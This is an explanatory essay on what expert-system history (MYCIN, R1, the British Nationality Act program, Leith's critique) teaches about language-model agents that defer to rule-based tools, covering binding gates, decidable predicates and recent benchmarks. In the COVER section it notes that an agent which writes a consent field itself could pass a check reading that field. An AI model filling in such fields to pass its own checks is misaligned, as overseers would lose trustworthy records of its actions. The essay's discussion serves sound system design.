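# What expert system history teaches about AI agents that defer to rule-based tools

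## Expert systems, rule-based tools and the agents that now call them

An expert system is a computer program that reproduces an expert's decisions in a narrow field by applying if-then rules, which its builders take from that expert or from written sources such as statutes and manuals. Companies, hospitals and government agencies adopted these programs between the 1970s and the 1990s. Expert systems are one kind of rule-based tool, meaning a program that returns a verdict ("eligible", "prohibited", "safe") by applying rules fixed in advance. A benefits calculator is a rule-based tool, and so is the check that stops a bank transfer above a set limit.

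AI agents now use these tools too. An agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that carries out a task over several steps and can call other programs. An agent defers to a tool when it acts on the tool's conclusion instead of its own judgement of the case. For about twenty years, people deferred to expert systems or declined to, and their written accounts are the closest precedent for agents that use rule-based tools.

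### How rules produce a verdict

Durkin (1990), in *Application of Expert Systems in the Sciences*, describes the usual parts of an expert system. The knowledge base holds the general rules. The working memory holds the facts of the case, both those the user enters and those the program infers. The inference engine applies the rules to the facts. The user answers the program's questions and can ask "why" a question has come up or "how" the program reached its conclusion.

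In an expert system, the rules are separate from the engine that applies them, so an expert can, at least in principle, read and change them without touching anything else. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) treats this separation as a key feature of the approach. An ordinary payroll program contains knowledge about tax too, but its programmers have built that knowledge into the code. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) points out that anyone who wanted tax advice from such a program would have to recode it.

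The rules themselves can read much like English. NAVEX, a NASA program for space shuttle navigation, had one that excluded a radar station with a bias problem from the current round of processing, unless there was no other station to process; *Expert Systems Wall*, a document in the Computer History Museum's archive, reproduces it. Legal rules have the same shape, exceptions included. Here is an invented heating allowance in three rules:

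- Rule 1: IF the claimant is resident in the district AND the household has a low income, THEN the claimant is eligible.
- Rule 2: IF the claimant has lived in the district for the past twelve months without a break, THEN the claimant is resident in the district.
- Rule 3: IF the household's monthly income is below £1,500, THEN the household has a low income.

Each condition in such a rule is a predicate. Suppose a clerk wants to know whether a claimant is eligible. In backward chaining, the engine starts from that conclusion and works back towards the facts. Rule 1 would establish eligibility, so the engine checks its first condition, residence. Working memory holds nothing on residence, but Rule 2 would establish it, so the engine moves on to Rule 2's condition. No rule concludes how long somebody has lived somewhere, so the program prompts the clerk for the answer. (If the clerk types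 "why" at this point, the program displays Rule 2.) The clerk enters fourteen months, Rule 2 fires, and the engine adds "resident" to working memory. The engine then returns to Rule 1, where the income condition leads it to Rule 3 and a second question. The clerk enters £1,320, Rule 3 fires, then Rule 1, and the verdict is "eligible". If the clerk had entered eight months, the program could have stopped without displaying the income question.

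Forward chaining works in the opposite direction. Both facts are already in working memory, perhaps because another program has put them there, and the engine looks for rules whose conditions hold. Rules 2 and 3 fire on the first pass and Rule 1 fires on the second, giving the same verdict. Backward chaining suits a consultation, where every question takes somebody's time, while forward chaining suits cases whose data arrive all at once. *A Natural History of Expert Systems* (1989) explains that R1, also known as XCON, used forward chaining to derive a workable set of components from a customer's order for a Digital Equipment Corporation VAX computer and the constraints at the site.

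The designer of a rule-based system decides how it treats a missing fact. In 1986 Sergot, Kowalski and colleagues published the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program that used negation as failure, which treats whatever the engine cannot prove as false. Under that convention, if nobody knows a claimant's length of residence, the result is "not eligible". Someone who sees only that result can't tell whether the rules excluded the claimant or the file was incomplete. Other rule languages have a third value besides true and false. In FrameX, the rule engine used by Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a program can declare that a missing fact is "unknown".

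Some systems also reasoned with degrees of confidence. MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford, attached numerical certainty factors to its facts and inferences, so that "may" could become 0.7. Durkin calls the method ad hoc, with no formal mathematical basis, and says it was the most common of its kind in 1990.

### The boom and what became of it

The main dates run as follows.

- 1976–1977: Shortliffe describes MYCIN, and Duda and colleagues describe PROSPECTOR, a program for mineral exploration.
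- 1980: McDermott describes R1.
- 1981: Two companies spin off from Stanford's Heuristic Programming Project, an event that Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, quotes a contemporary as calling the start of the industry.
- 1982: Japan begins its "fifth generation" computing project, and American government money for the field follows.
- 1985: More than 7,500 people attend the international AI conference in Los Angeles. Gaines remembers "the atmosphere of a rock concert".
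- 1986: Buchanan (1986), in *Expert systems*, lists about sixty systems in field test or routine use.
- 1989: A conference series begins that accepts only papers on deployed AI applications.
- 1993: The period of *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* ends, with 440 systems in use on record. Ninety-seven percent of the papers date from 1986 or later.

Senator puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985. Gaines reprints a forecast from that year that expert system sales would rise from $74 million in 1985 to $810 million in 1990, and the whole AI market from $719 million to over $4.2 billion. About half of the 1985 total was for special computers. Fifteen years later, Gaines could find no sign that the forecast had come true. Durkin reports that over two thirds of the Fortune 1000 companies had expert system projects under development. This is now repeated as the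 much stronger claim that two thirds of the Fortune 500 used the technology in daily business.

The industry shrank, in large part because of the cost of upkeep, but the rules stayed in use as part of ordinary software. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of the Stanford work, told a reunion of pioneers about some Oracle employees who came to his tutorial in the mid-1980s and decided by the afternoon coffee break that they could put the whole thing inside their own database. In the transcript, the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the market analyst Paul Harmon adds that the later vendors of "business rules" software were all old expert system vendors. Gaines gives the example of Nexpert, an expert system tool whose maker became Blaze Software and sold the same modelling tools as a business-rules layer for corporate databases.

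Harmon also distinguishes expert systems from business rules. Expert systems were meant to capture knowledge that experts often could not put into words. Business rules were far easier to collect because almost all of them came from procedures already written in rulebooks. A tool that an agent calls to check a benefit claim or a fee schedule is probably closer to a business rules system, so the old complaints about how hard it is to interview experts apply less to it than the complaints about what happens once the rules are running.

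Senator compares the expert system boom with the present AI boom. In each, one technique dominated the field and needed special hardware. The present boom is much larger. Eight papers at the first conference of the American AI association, in 1980, had "expert" in their titles, while 264 at its 2025 conference named large language models in theirs. Corporate investment in AI of every kind passed $252 billion in 2024. In the 1980s, small companies sold special machines in small numbers until cheaper general-purpose workstations overtook them, whereas today's hardware comes from some of the richest companies in the world. People wrote expert system rules by hand and could inspect them, but a language model learns from uncurated text and stores the result as numbers that are difficult or impossible for people to examine. According to Senator, a boom can end in disillusionment, as it did with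 expert systems, in a slow deflation after which the technique becomes one component among others, or in an "explosion", in which the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world.

This comparison doesn't fit agents that defer to rule-based tools, because it puts the language model in the expert system's place. In these agents, a rule-based tool still applies the rules, and the language model replaces the person who used it. Whether the boom ends makes little difference to that arrangement.

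### Who wrote the record

Much of what survives about expert systems comes from people who built or sold them. Feigenbaum, first author of the best-known collection of cases, *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), had helped to start two expert system companies. One reviewer in the journal's *Book Reviews* warned of the book's "bias towards success stories". Another wrote that for every system dealing with real problems there were many that were "at best demonstrators", and admitted being tempted to write "fifty" instead of "many". Even the successes are hard to count. A reviewer in another part of the same *Book Reviews* wrote that the chemical company Du Pont reputedly had over 200 systems, while an executive quoted by the first reviewer spoke of seventy in routine use.

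The published record is also selective. A conference that accepts only deployed applications excludes systems that their users refused, and the count of 440 business systems covers only those that people published. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins surveyed British users for the Alvey Directorate, a government research programme of the 1980s, and found less impressive results. Organisations in the more experienced group might have two to five working applications, most of them produced by tiny teams with modest goals, and "some famous names in the field" had yet to deliver anything into business use.

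Secrecy complicates this because it hid successes as well as failures. At the 2018 reunion, Brian McCune described a military signal-analysis system that was built for $1 million and that a senior client said had saved $500 million. He could say very little else about it. Besides being too rosy, the published record therefore has little on the unexciting systems that did routine work for years.

Medicine has better evidence, because later decision-support programs were tested in randomised trials. In *Computerized clinical decision support systems for therapeutic drug monitoring and dosing*, a review of such trials, the system's developers had also written up the trial in 17 of 29 studies. *Effects of computerized clinical decision support systems on practitioner performance* (Haynes and Wilczynski, 2010) cites an earlier review of 100 trials of all types of system. Of these, 52 measured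 clinical outcomes and only seven found a statistically significant benefit to patients, though most of the trials were too small to detect one. A success figure reported by a system's own builder in the 1980s, without a control group, deserves less weight than the findings of either review.

### How an agent calls a rule-based tool

A developer gives the language model each tool's name, purpose and required inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format with the values filled in. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers tools from a calculator to a full desktop environment, and presents the Model Context Protocol as a standard way to connect them.

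An agent in the office that pays the heating allowance might receive a claim with a tenancy agreement and a payslip. The agent reads that the tenancy began fourteen months ago and that the household earns £1,320 a month, passes those two values to a tool that contains the three rules, and receives the verdict "eligible". It then approves the claim and drafts the letter. The tool receives only the two values, not the documents, so if the agent misreads the payslip, the tool will apply the rules correctly to the wrong income.

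*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a working system with a similar division. Fixed rules settle every question that depends only on structured data, such as which version of the fee schedule applies on a given date and whether two billing codes exclude each other. The language model judges whether the doctor's notes support the claim. Some tools offer more than a verdict. Handschuh and colleagues' engine lets a model request an explanation, the reason something does not follow, and the evidence that would settle an open question. These operations closely resemble the "how" and "why" of 1990.

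How much freedom the agent has after receiving a verdict depends on how the developer has connected the tool. If the tool is advisory, the agent may weigh the verdict and reject it. Clinical decision support has long given clinicians this choice. The program matches the patient to a knowledge base and makes a recommendation, and the clinician, in Haynes and Wilczynski's words, "then chooses whether or not to employ" it. In the benefits office, the agent could approve a claim that the tool had turned down.

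A binding gate removes that choice. Handschuh and colleagues call this pattern "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose", in which the model proposes an answer or action and the rules admit it, narrow it, or refuse it with a reason. The agent in the benefits office could still conclude that a refusal was wrong, but it could not issue the payment.

A one-way arrangement lies between these, in which the agent may be stricter than the tool but never more lenient. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) adopts it for checking the work of other agents, so that a model's approval never overrides a mechanical rejection. Handschuh and colleagues describe a general form, the "Fail-Safe Union", where the strictest verdict from any source wins and a source that fails to answer is treated as cautious. They report figures from a hackathon entry, an invoice-paying agent built on a small language model. Of 300 synthetic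 invoices that should not have been paid, the model alone paid 178, the coded checks alone let through 89, and the two together let through none. The combination also held up 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, against 2 for the model alone. An earlier blind run, before the builders added further checks, is probably the fairer guide. In that run, the model alone paid 337 of 600, the coded checks alone let through 174, and the two together let through 29. Handschuh and colleagues took all these figures from the entrants' files and did not rerun the tests.

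The one-way arrangement, in which an agent may be stricter than the rules but not more lenient, makes sense only where mistaken strictness does much less harm than mistaken leniency. Holding an invoice may delay payment by a day, but refusing a heating allowance in January does the claimant more serious harm. In the benefits office, a stricter agent should therefore be able to send a claim to a human official, but not to refuse people whom the rules would pay.

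### Fixed rules and learned classifiers

A tool that returns a verdict is rule-based, in the sense used here, if it applies conditions that a person wrote. If a rule in such a hard-coded classifier is wrong for one claimant, it is wrong for every claimant with the same facts until somebody changes it. A learned classifier, such as a model trained to flag dangerous messages, draws its line between "safe" and "unsafe" from examples, and nobody can point to the condition that decided a case. An agent that asks a second language model for a ruling is consulting a learned classifier, however official the answer sounds.

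The difference matters most when a provider updates a model. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested language models on rules with nested exceptions, of the form "required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right on an invented spacecraft statute, and it failed the other seven again in all ten repeat runs of each. By April most of those failures had disappeared under the same model name, with no announced change. GPT-5.4 likewise went from 96.6% to 100% on a set of insurance cases. Both models improved, and both now have successors, but an office that had tested its agent in March would have been running a different agent in April without knowing it.

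Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a fixed rule engine. Their engine scored perfectly on all 225 of their scenarios, which they say follows from running the rules as written. This result shows that the engine applies its rules correctly, but not whether those rules match the law. Their test on 949 cases from LegalBench, a set of legal tasks that other people wrote, is more informative. The engine was also significantly more accurate than three leading models on those cases.

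A rule-based tool can be much better than the model at its own step and still change few final results. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), a study of treatment planning from clinical guidelines, removing the coded calculator for tumour stage cut exact staging accuracy by 18.8 points but reduced agreement on the end result by only 1.3 points.

### The agent in the user's seat

The user of an expert system supplied the facts, read the verdict, and decided whether to act on it. An agent with a rule-based tool does the same. Like the clerk or doctor who used the older systems, it also has its own view of the case, without which it could not be said to defer. The history of expert systems is useful for understanding agents because of this similarity, but the similarity is only partial. The clerk could see the claimant across the desk, and would start to complain about the program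 after the third odd verdict in a week. An agent works from the documents it receives, may begin each case with no memory of the last, and can decide thousands of cases before anyone notices a pattern.

Where the comparison holds, the history of expert systems teaches most about brittleness, maintenance and trust. A rule-based tool is brittle when it does well on familiar cases but fails abruptly, without warning, on cases the people who wrote its rules did not foresee. Senator lists brittleness among the main reasons people came to see expert systems as a failed technology. For example, suppose a claimant for the heating allowance gave up a flat during a four-month hospital stay in the next county, and then came back. The claimant fails Rule 2, although whoever wrote the rule would surely have let the stay count.

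Maintenance is the work of keeping rules correct as the world changes. Harmon reckoned that a knowledge base handed to a new owner would be out of date within a year or two. If the council raises the income limit to £1,650 and nobody edits Rule 3, the tool will keep returning verdicts in the same form as before.

For the user, both problems are about trust. The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on the tool according to how often it is right in the kind of case at hand. An agent that follows every verdict will turn down the hospital patient, and one that overrides the tool whenever its own reading differs gains nothing from calling it.

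## Choosing which judgements to hand to fixed rules

An agent can sensibly trust a tool's verdict only on a question that fixed rules can answer. The tool's builder must check this one predicate at a time, because a single legal duty often mixes predicates that rules can decide with others that need judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A rule can calculate from two timestamps whether the disclosure was on time, but somebody has to judge whether the conflict is material by weighing who stands to gain, how much, and what a client would want to know.

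### Telling the two kinds of predicate apart

Rhodes calls a predicate decidable if a fixed procedure, applied to stated facts, gives the exact answer with no interpretation. Any other predicate needs judgement. The distinction doesn't depend on difficulty. Counting business days across several countries' public holidays is tedious, but a program can do it. Anyone can see that an adviser's conflict of interest is material if he owns half of the company whose shares he is recommending, but deciding that it is material still takes judgement.

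Even "within three business days" needs some interpretation before a program can apply it. The three days might run from when the conflict arose or from when the firm learned of it, and a message sent at 11 p.m. might or might not count for that day. A lawyer can settle these questions once for all future cases, after which the program only compares dates. Nobody can do the same for "material" without changing the rule. If the firm declared any interest above £10,000 material, a program could apply that test, but it would clear a £9,000 interest that matters a great deal to an adviser in debt.

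Lawmakers can replace a question of fact with one that requires judgement. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence to Help Solve the Crisis* (Berman and Hafner, 1989) describes a home buyer who asks a broker whether a house has water problems. The broker honestly answers "Not to my knowledge", and a few weeks later the basement floods. Under the older law of fraud, the broker was liable only if he knew that his statement was false. Under a newer rule, he must have made "a reasonably competent and diligent inspection". A court applying the newer rule must decide what such an inspection involves before deciding whether the broker made one. Under the older rule, the two sides may still disagree about what the broker knew. A program cannot settle that disagreement, but it can apply the rule once somebody has.

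Rhodes uses "over-claiming" for the mistake of handing a judgement to code. For example, a program that checks whether a disclosure is "material" by looking for any mention of a conflict will clear every disclosure that mentions one, and its wrong verdicts will look the same as its right ones. "Under-claiming" is the reverse mistake, such as paying for a language model call to compare two dates. This wastes money, but the builder can see the charge on the bill. Over-claiming is much harder to notice, so a predicate that the builder is unsure about should usually go to a judge, human or model.

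### The British Nationality Act as a program

A group at Imperial College in London made the best-known attempt to run a statute as a program, described in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986). They chose the 1981 Act because it was fairly self-contained and, in the summer of 1983, too new for court decisions to have complicated it. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The whole translation came to about 500 rules, and a demonstration version on a small microcomputer ran about 150 of them.

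The Act's upper-level rules are concrete. For example, someone born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent was a citizen or settled there. To answer a question about a baby called Peter, the program worked backwards from "Peter is a British citizen" to his date of birth, his place of birth and his father's status, and prompted the user for any facts it lacked.

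Vague phrases such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse" appear only at the lowest level of detail. The program did not try to decide whether such a condition held, but assumed it did and gave a qualified answer, such as that the person is a citizen if he is of good character. It handled ministerial discretion similarly. Where the Secretary of State may treat a period of twelve months as six years, one rule covers the ordinary case and another applies only if the minister has decided to do so.

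Qualified answers are a good design for agents too, because they separate what the rules have settled from what remains open. But the program didn't always do this. In a sample consultation from Sergot and colleagues, the user has to answer yes or no when asked whether Peter's father had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971. This is itself a legal question, and they suggest that a human expert or another program might answer it. If the user is an agent, its language model will answer it. The tool then returns a plain "citizen", and nobody reading the verdict can tell that it depends on the model's answer about a different statute.

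Some of the apparently mechanical parts were difficult as well. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. The program used negation as failure, which treats anything that cannot be proved as false. If nobody knew who the parents were, the program could not prove that either of them qualified, so it concluded that neither did. It then treated the contrary as shown and concluded that the child was not a citizen, the opposite of the result the Act was meant to produce. Sergot and colleagues rewrote the condition so that nothing counts against the child until both parents have been identified, and they left the remaining questions about the parents to the user. They also noticed that the Act has no provision for a child whose parents are found later and turn out not to qualify.

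The experiment showed that a large part of a real statute can run as a program whose rules stay close to the statute's wording. Its builders hoped this closeness would also make later amendments easier to encode. Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act saw the program in January 1984 and remarked that such a program could help with drafting. But the experiment did not show that the program's answers were legally correct. Its builders tried it on a limited number of real and hypothetical people, never meant it for working use, and stressed that they had not tackled legal reasoning in general. *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, a later assessment by the law and computing research project COHUBICOL, adds that only courts and tribunals can settle the meaning of a vague term authoritatively. A user who types "yes" to good character may therefore get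 an answer that no court would accept.

### Leith's objection

Philip Leith started a doctorate on legal expert systems in about 1981 and soon turned against them. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) argues that they depended on a false picture of law as an agreed core of rules that a technician can extract and run. The barristers he and a colleague interviewed valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of the law itself. One told them that the success of almost every case depended on the judge. Another described licensing law, where the parties have money at stake and pay to argue over every word of the statute. Leith calls law "agonistic", meaning that a legal position takes shape in a contest with an opposing one. He illustrates this by imagining two users of expert systems in court, each presenting the judge with a printout.

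Leith also blames the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose *The Concept of Law* (1961) influenced many British lawyers. Hart held that the general words in rules have an "open texture", meaning that they apply clearly to a core of cases and uncertainly at the edges. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but may not cover a child's pedal car. Leith thinks Hart's confidence that most law lies in the agreed core made lawyers so receptive to expert systems. Open texture explains why fixed rules give no clear answer in some cases, but it is an awkward argument against them because it also implies that they work well in the rest.

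The heating allowance claimant who spent four months in hospital is one of these edge cases. The condition "lived in the district for the past twelve months without a break" is decidable for nearly every claimant, but for this one only if someone has said beforehand whether a hospital stay counts as a break.

The Latent Damage System of 1988, one of the few legal expert systems available to the public, dealt with the time limits for suing over damage that is hidden at first. It was built by Richard Susskind and Phillip Capper, a respected lawyer who had also worked as a programmer. According to Leith, it covered six pages of dense legislation and was meant for expert users. A short, difficult statute with many dates is a sensible choice for fixed rules. But Leith gives no usage figures, so the system is better evidence of what a good lawyer thought worth encoding than of what lawyers came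 to rely on.

Leith writes that anyone who examines a supposedly working legal expert system will find that nobody uses it and that it is not much more than "a list of boxes to tick". He took part in a bitter argument over research money and admits that his early attack was less measured than it might have been. But his example of a sentencing program called CASE is a useful warning. Its designer believed that if the program organised the rules, magistrates could concentrate on the matters within their discretion. The program never got beyond demonstrations. Leith says the difficult part of a magistrate's work was not technical law, so the designer had encoded the part of the job that gave the least trouble.

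Defenders of rule-based systems reply that most legal decisions are made outside litigation. Berman and Hafner agree with much of the criticism, and expected programs that treat law as abstract rules to do little for the courts, because lawyers base their decisions on how a judge will apply a rule to particular facts. But much routine legal work is done by people such as welfare administrators and insurance claims adjusters, who are short of time and information. Berman and Hafner write that a rule-based system could help an administrator determine that someone who has turned 65 is entitled to a retirement benefit, but could not resolve a dispute about whether an illness had caused a disability that qualifies for compensation.

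This reply is mostly right. Barristers see the cases that somebody has chosen to contest, and people don't hire them to argue about whether a claimant is 65. The reply is weaker when people cannot afford to contest a decision. A claimant with a good argument about a hospital stay may accept the refusal, and the office will then count the case as routine. One office may also decide both age and disability, sometimes on the same form, so it is safer to classify each predicate separately than to declare a whole department's work routine.

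Leith mentions the yes-or-no questions on a British health advice website as an example of a decision tree, an old and simple technique that he considers only a distant relative of an expert system. Many of the tools that agents call are no more complex than that. He objects to claims that a program contains a lawyer's expertise, so his objection doesn't apply to a tool that is only said to check dates and income limits.

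### Asking a language model to sort the predicates

In all these projects, a person had time to decide what the rules would cover. An agent in a bank or a hospital may have to apply rulebooks that its builder did not write and that nobody has sorted into judgements fixed rules can make and judgements they can't. Rhodes cites a count of over a million binding restrictions in US federal regulations. Programs that compile written policy into code depend on the same sorting. The obvious shortcut is to ask a language model which predicates are decidable.

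Rhodes, who works for the company Confidential Core AI, tested this shortcut by having Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each label 832 predicates as decidable or needing judgement. Two hundred were clear cases. The rest came from the EU AI Act, guidance from the US securities regulator FINRA, the rules of a working credit agent, and a synthetic set. Rhodes ran repeated trials under different instructions, making about 22,000 model calls in total.

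Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance would produce. Kappa between pairs of models was 0.92 to 0.99 on the clear cases, but only 0.20 to 0.50 on the two regulatory texts. At least one model disagreed with the others on 65% of the predicates from the EU AI Act and 52% of those from FINRA.

The models did not err in a consistent direction either. The table includes a fifth model, a small reasoning model that Rhodes added later. By the study's reference labels, 66% of the regulatory predicates were decidable.

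| Model | Regulatory predicates labelled decidable | Judgement predicates in the agent's rules labelled decidable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 32.5% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.8% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet | 65.8% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 73.2% | 92% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulations but the most permissive of the original four on the agent's rules, so a builder who chose it for its caution would have been misled. All the models over-claimed substantially on the agent's rules. Rhodes suggests that they did so because such rules look mechanical. For example, one rule forbids the agent from setting a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. The field name resembles a database column, but whether the customer gave explicit consent depends on what they said in a conversation.

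The models may disagree because the predicates are ambiguous, in which case careful people would disagree too, or because the instructions are vague. To test the second explanation, Rhodes gave the models much longer instructions, with a decision procedure and eight worked examples. Disagreement on the EU AI Act fell from 65% to 34%, but the new agreement was not very accurate. On the 71 regulatory predicates where the longer instructions had produced unanimity, the models' shared answer was right 57.7% of the time. Labelling all of them "decidable" would have scored 74.6%. With eight different but equally correct examples, the models agreed on a partly different set of predicates and were right on 75.9% of those. The longer instructions did not reduce disagreement on the agent's rules.

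These accuracy figures depend on the reference labels, which another language model assigned for the regulatory texts. Rhodes repeated the test on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted, and agreement between the models was again low, at 0.34 to 0.48. But this time every model leaned towards caution, possibly because these were whole rules and not single predicates. The evidence of shared over-claiming is weaker still. It comes from 24 judgement predicates from one credit agent, and 20 of those are marked in the rulebook for both a coded check and a judge, so a model that called one of them decidable was arguably half right. The models are also mostly old. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the fifth model is far smaller than current leading models, so we can't tell from this study whether the leading models would sort better. The low agreement on regulatory text is the firmest result,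 because it does not depend on the labels.

### COVER

The remedy that Rhodes proposes is a procedure called COVER, short for "corroborate-then-verify". It first asks several models to label each predicate, and treats a unanimous "decidable" only as a nomination. A model then writes the check that the predicate implies, consisting of some named inputs and a rule for combining them. The check has to pass four tests:

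- It must do more than restate the predicate as a single input. A check whose only input is "conflict is material" has settled nothing.
- It must read fields that the surrounding system records and the agent cannot write.
- Changing an input must be able to change the result.
- The result must stay the same when neutral rewording alters the record but not its meaning.

If a predicate's check fails any of the tests, a judge decides the predicate instead. The consent example fails the second test. The agent itself fills in "customer_consent_logged", so a check that reads the field would only confirm the agent's own account of what it did.

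Unanimity alone admitted 41 of the credit agent's 73 predicates, seven of them wrongly, while COVER's tests admitted 20, three of them wrongly. Precision rose only from 83% to 85%, and the number of predicates that code could handle fell by half. Rhodes wanted to beat unanimity's precision without losing so much coverage, and acknowledges that COVER missed that target. An earlier version, which admitted a check if its results matched those of a judging model, did worse. Checks that matched the judge closely were no more likely to belong to decidable predicates, because the judge had the same blind spots as the nominating models.

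COVER is therefore hard to recommend as an automatic sorter. But its first two tests are worth keeping, because a reviewer can apply them to a draft tool in an afternoon without using any models. The reviewer lists the inputs of each check, strikes out any check that only renames its predicate, and asks who writes each remaining field.

### How errors compound

An error rate that is tolerable for one predicate can make a whole rule unreliable. Suppose a model sorts each predicate correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will sort all the predicates in a five-predicate rule correctly about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and all those in a ten-predicate rule about 35% of the time. If its accuracy per predicate is 99%, these figures rise to about 95% and 90%.

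Real mistakes are probably not independent. If they cluster in a few badly worded rules, more rules will be free of mistakes, but the flawed ones will go wrong in case after case. Not every mistake produces a wrong verdict. Sending a date comparison to a language model wastes money but will usually still give the right answer. The harmful mistakes are over-claimed predicates, which are handed to fixed rules even though they need judgement, and one of them can be enough to make a verdict worthless.

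### What fixed rules do better

The best argument for handing predicates to fixed rules concerns the way they combine. In the invented spacecraft statute on which Simpson and colleagues tested language models, pilots need 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt in every case. Let A stand for having the hours and the licence, B for being 60 or over, C for an orbital mission, and D for having 1,000 hours. A person meets the requirement if

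A or (B and not C) or D

is true. Take someone aged 25 with 1,500 hours and no licence. A is false and B is false, but D is true, so the person qualifies. A rule engine cannot get this wrong once somebody has written the formula correctly. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got it right in one run out of three and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none, while GPT-5.4 got it right every time.

When Simpson and colleagues told Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption separately, its accuracy on the 68 cases fell from 90% to 65%. Its wrongful refusals dropped from seven to four, but it also wrongly approved 20 people, including some with 499 hours.

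Most of these failures had disappeared by April, when Opus 4.6, under the original instructions, was right on 67 of the 68 cases and the newer Opus 4.7 was right on all of them. Sonnet 4.6, however, slipped from 62 to 60. On two further sets of cases, which an immigration solicitor wrote from real British nationality requirements, the leading models had made no mistakes even in March. Models' difficulty with nested exceptions is therefore a weakening argument for fixed rules. A sounder argument is that a compiled rule will give the same answer next month even if the model changes.

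That answer may still be wrong. Simpson and colleagues distinguish three levels at which an error can enter. The first is finding the relevant text, where the builder may miss, for example, a circular that changed the heating allowance last spring. The second is formalisation, which turns the written rule into a form that a program can execute. If the regulation allows an income of up to and including £1,500 and the programmer writes "below £1,500", a household with exactly £1,500 will lose its allowance. The third is execution, where the program applies the rule to a case. A rule engine removes errors only at the third level. Their company's engine got a perfect score on its own 225 cases, but this shows only consistency, because the answer key was the same set of rules that the engine was running. Of the 225 cases, 58 were about insurance, and a non-lawyer wrote the expected answers for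 those.

The LegalBench tests are more useful for deciding which judgements to hand to rules. A language model read the facts of each case and filled in the inputs, and the engine combined them. Together they were right on 900 of 949 cases. They beat models working alone most clearly on rules with several parts. On hearsay, the combination was right on 45 of 47 cases, while the three models alone were right on 35 to 40. On a loan clause that stops borrowers from moving valuable assets out of their lenders' reach, the combination was right on all 27 cases and Sonnet 4.6 alone on 16.

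Simpson and colleagues had picked those tasks because they suited the engine, and had seen the test cases while tuning it. On six tasks drawn at random, mostly about classifying a single clause, the combination had no statistically significant lead over either Claude model. It beat GPT-5.4 by a wide margin, but much of that lead came from the prompt's format. On one task, removing the worked examples from the prompt raised GPT-5.4's score from 53.9% to 92.9%, compared with 97.4% for the combination. A stronger model also has less to gain from the engine. On the full set of hearsay cases, adding it raised Sonnet 4.6's score by almost 14 points and Opus 4.7's by about three.

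Of the combination's 49 errors, 46 came from the six random tasks, where the language model's reading of one clause practically decides the result. The hearsay rule also depends on judgement, such as whether a party is using a statement to prove that what it asserts is true. The model still made that judgement, and the engine only worked out what followed from it. The disclosure duty could be divided in the same way. A person or a model would decide whether the conflict is material and give reasons, while code would compare the dates and combine the two answers with any exceptions in the rulebook.

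## Writing the rules and testing them before anyone relies on them

A builder who has decided which predicates to hand to fixed rules can start by asking an expert for the rules, but experts are much better at correcting a program than at specifying one in advance. MYCIN's builders found that an expert could criticise rules more easily on specific cases than in the abstract. They explain in *Major Lessons from This Work* that their first versions of rules were often too general, which they discovered by running cases and looking at the conclusions.

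In the heating allowance example, an official asked to define residence will probably say "twelve months in the district without a break". If the same official sees the program refuse a claimant who spent four of those months in hospital, they will immediately say that a hospital stay shouldn't count as a break. The official already knew this, but being asked for a definition didn't bring it to mind.

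### R1 at Digital

The best account of this process concerns R1, the program that configured VAX computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers chose their own components, so most of the systems Digital sold were one of a kind. A typical order had about 90 parts, including cabinets, disk drives and cables, and many rules governed how they could fit together. Digital had tried several times to automate the job with ordinary software and failed.

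*The Formative Years*, McDermott's 1981 history of the project, describes how he built R1 at Carnegie-Mellon University. He began in December 1978 with two configuration manuals and a few days of tutoring from a Digital engineer. The prototype took about three months of one person's work and had about 250 rules. By April 1979 it could configure simple orders correctly. McDermott guessed that it contained about half the knowledge it needed. He soon found himself committed to delivering a program by the end of September that got at least 75% of orders right.

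McDermott spent the next five months giving R1 orders and showing the results to Digital's experts. When an expert objected to something, McDermott found the rule responsible and asked what was wrong with its conditions (McDermott, 1980, *R1*). He then changed the rule or split it in two, so that the program could distinguish two situations it had been treating alike. One mistake usually led to several new rules, because the expert would think of related problems.

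By the end of September R1 had about 750 rules, so the prototype had contained a third of the knowledge, not half. Special situations had needed twice as many rules as the basic task. McDermott had written two parts of the job as ordinary code after the experts swore they had nothing more to add about them. The experts were wrong, and he later had to replace the code with rules.

R1's developers had manuals to work from, but the manuals, the tutoring and some phone calls produced a program that could handle only the simple orders. This qualifies Paul Harmon's point that business rules are easier to collect because companies have already written them down.

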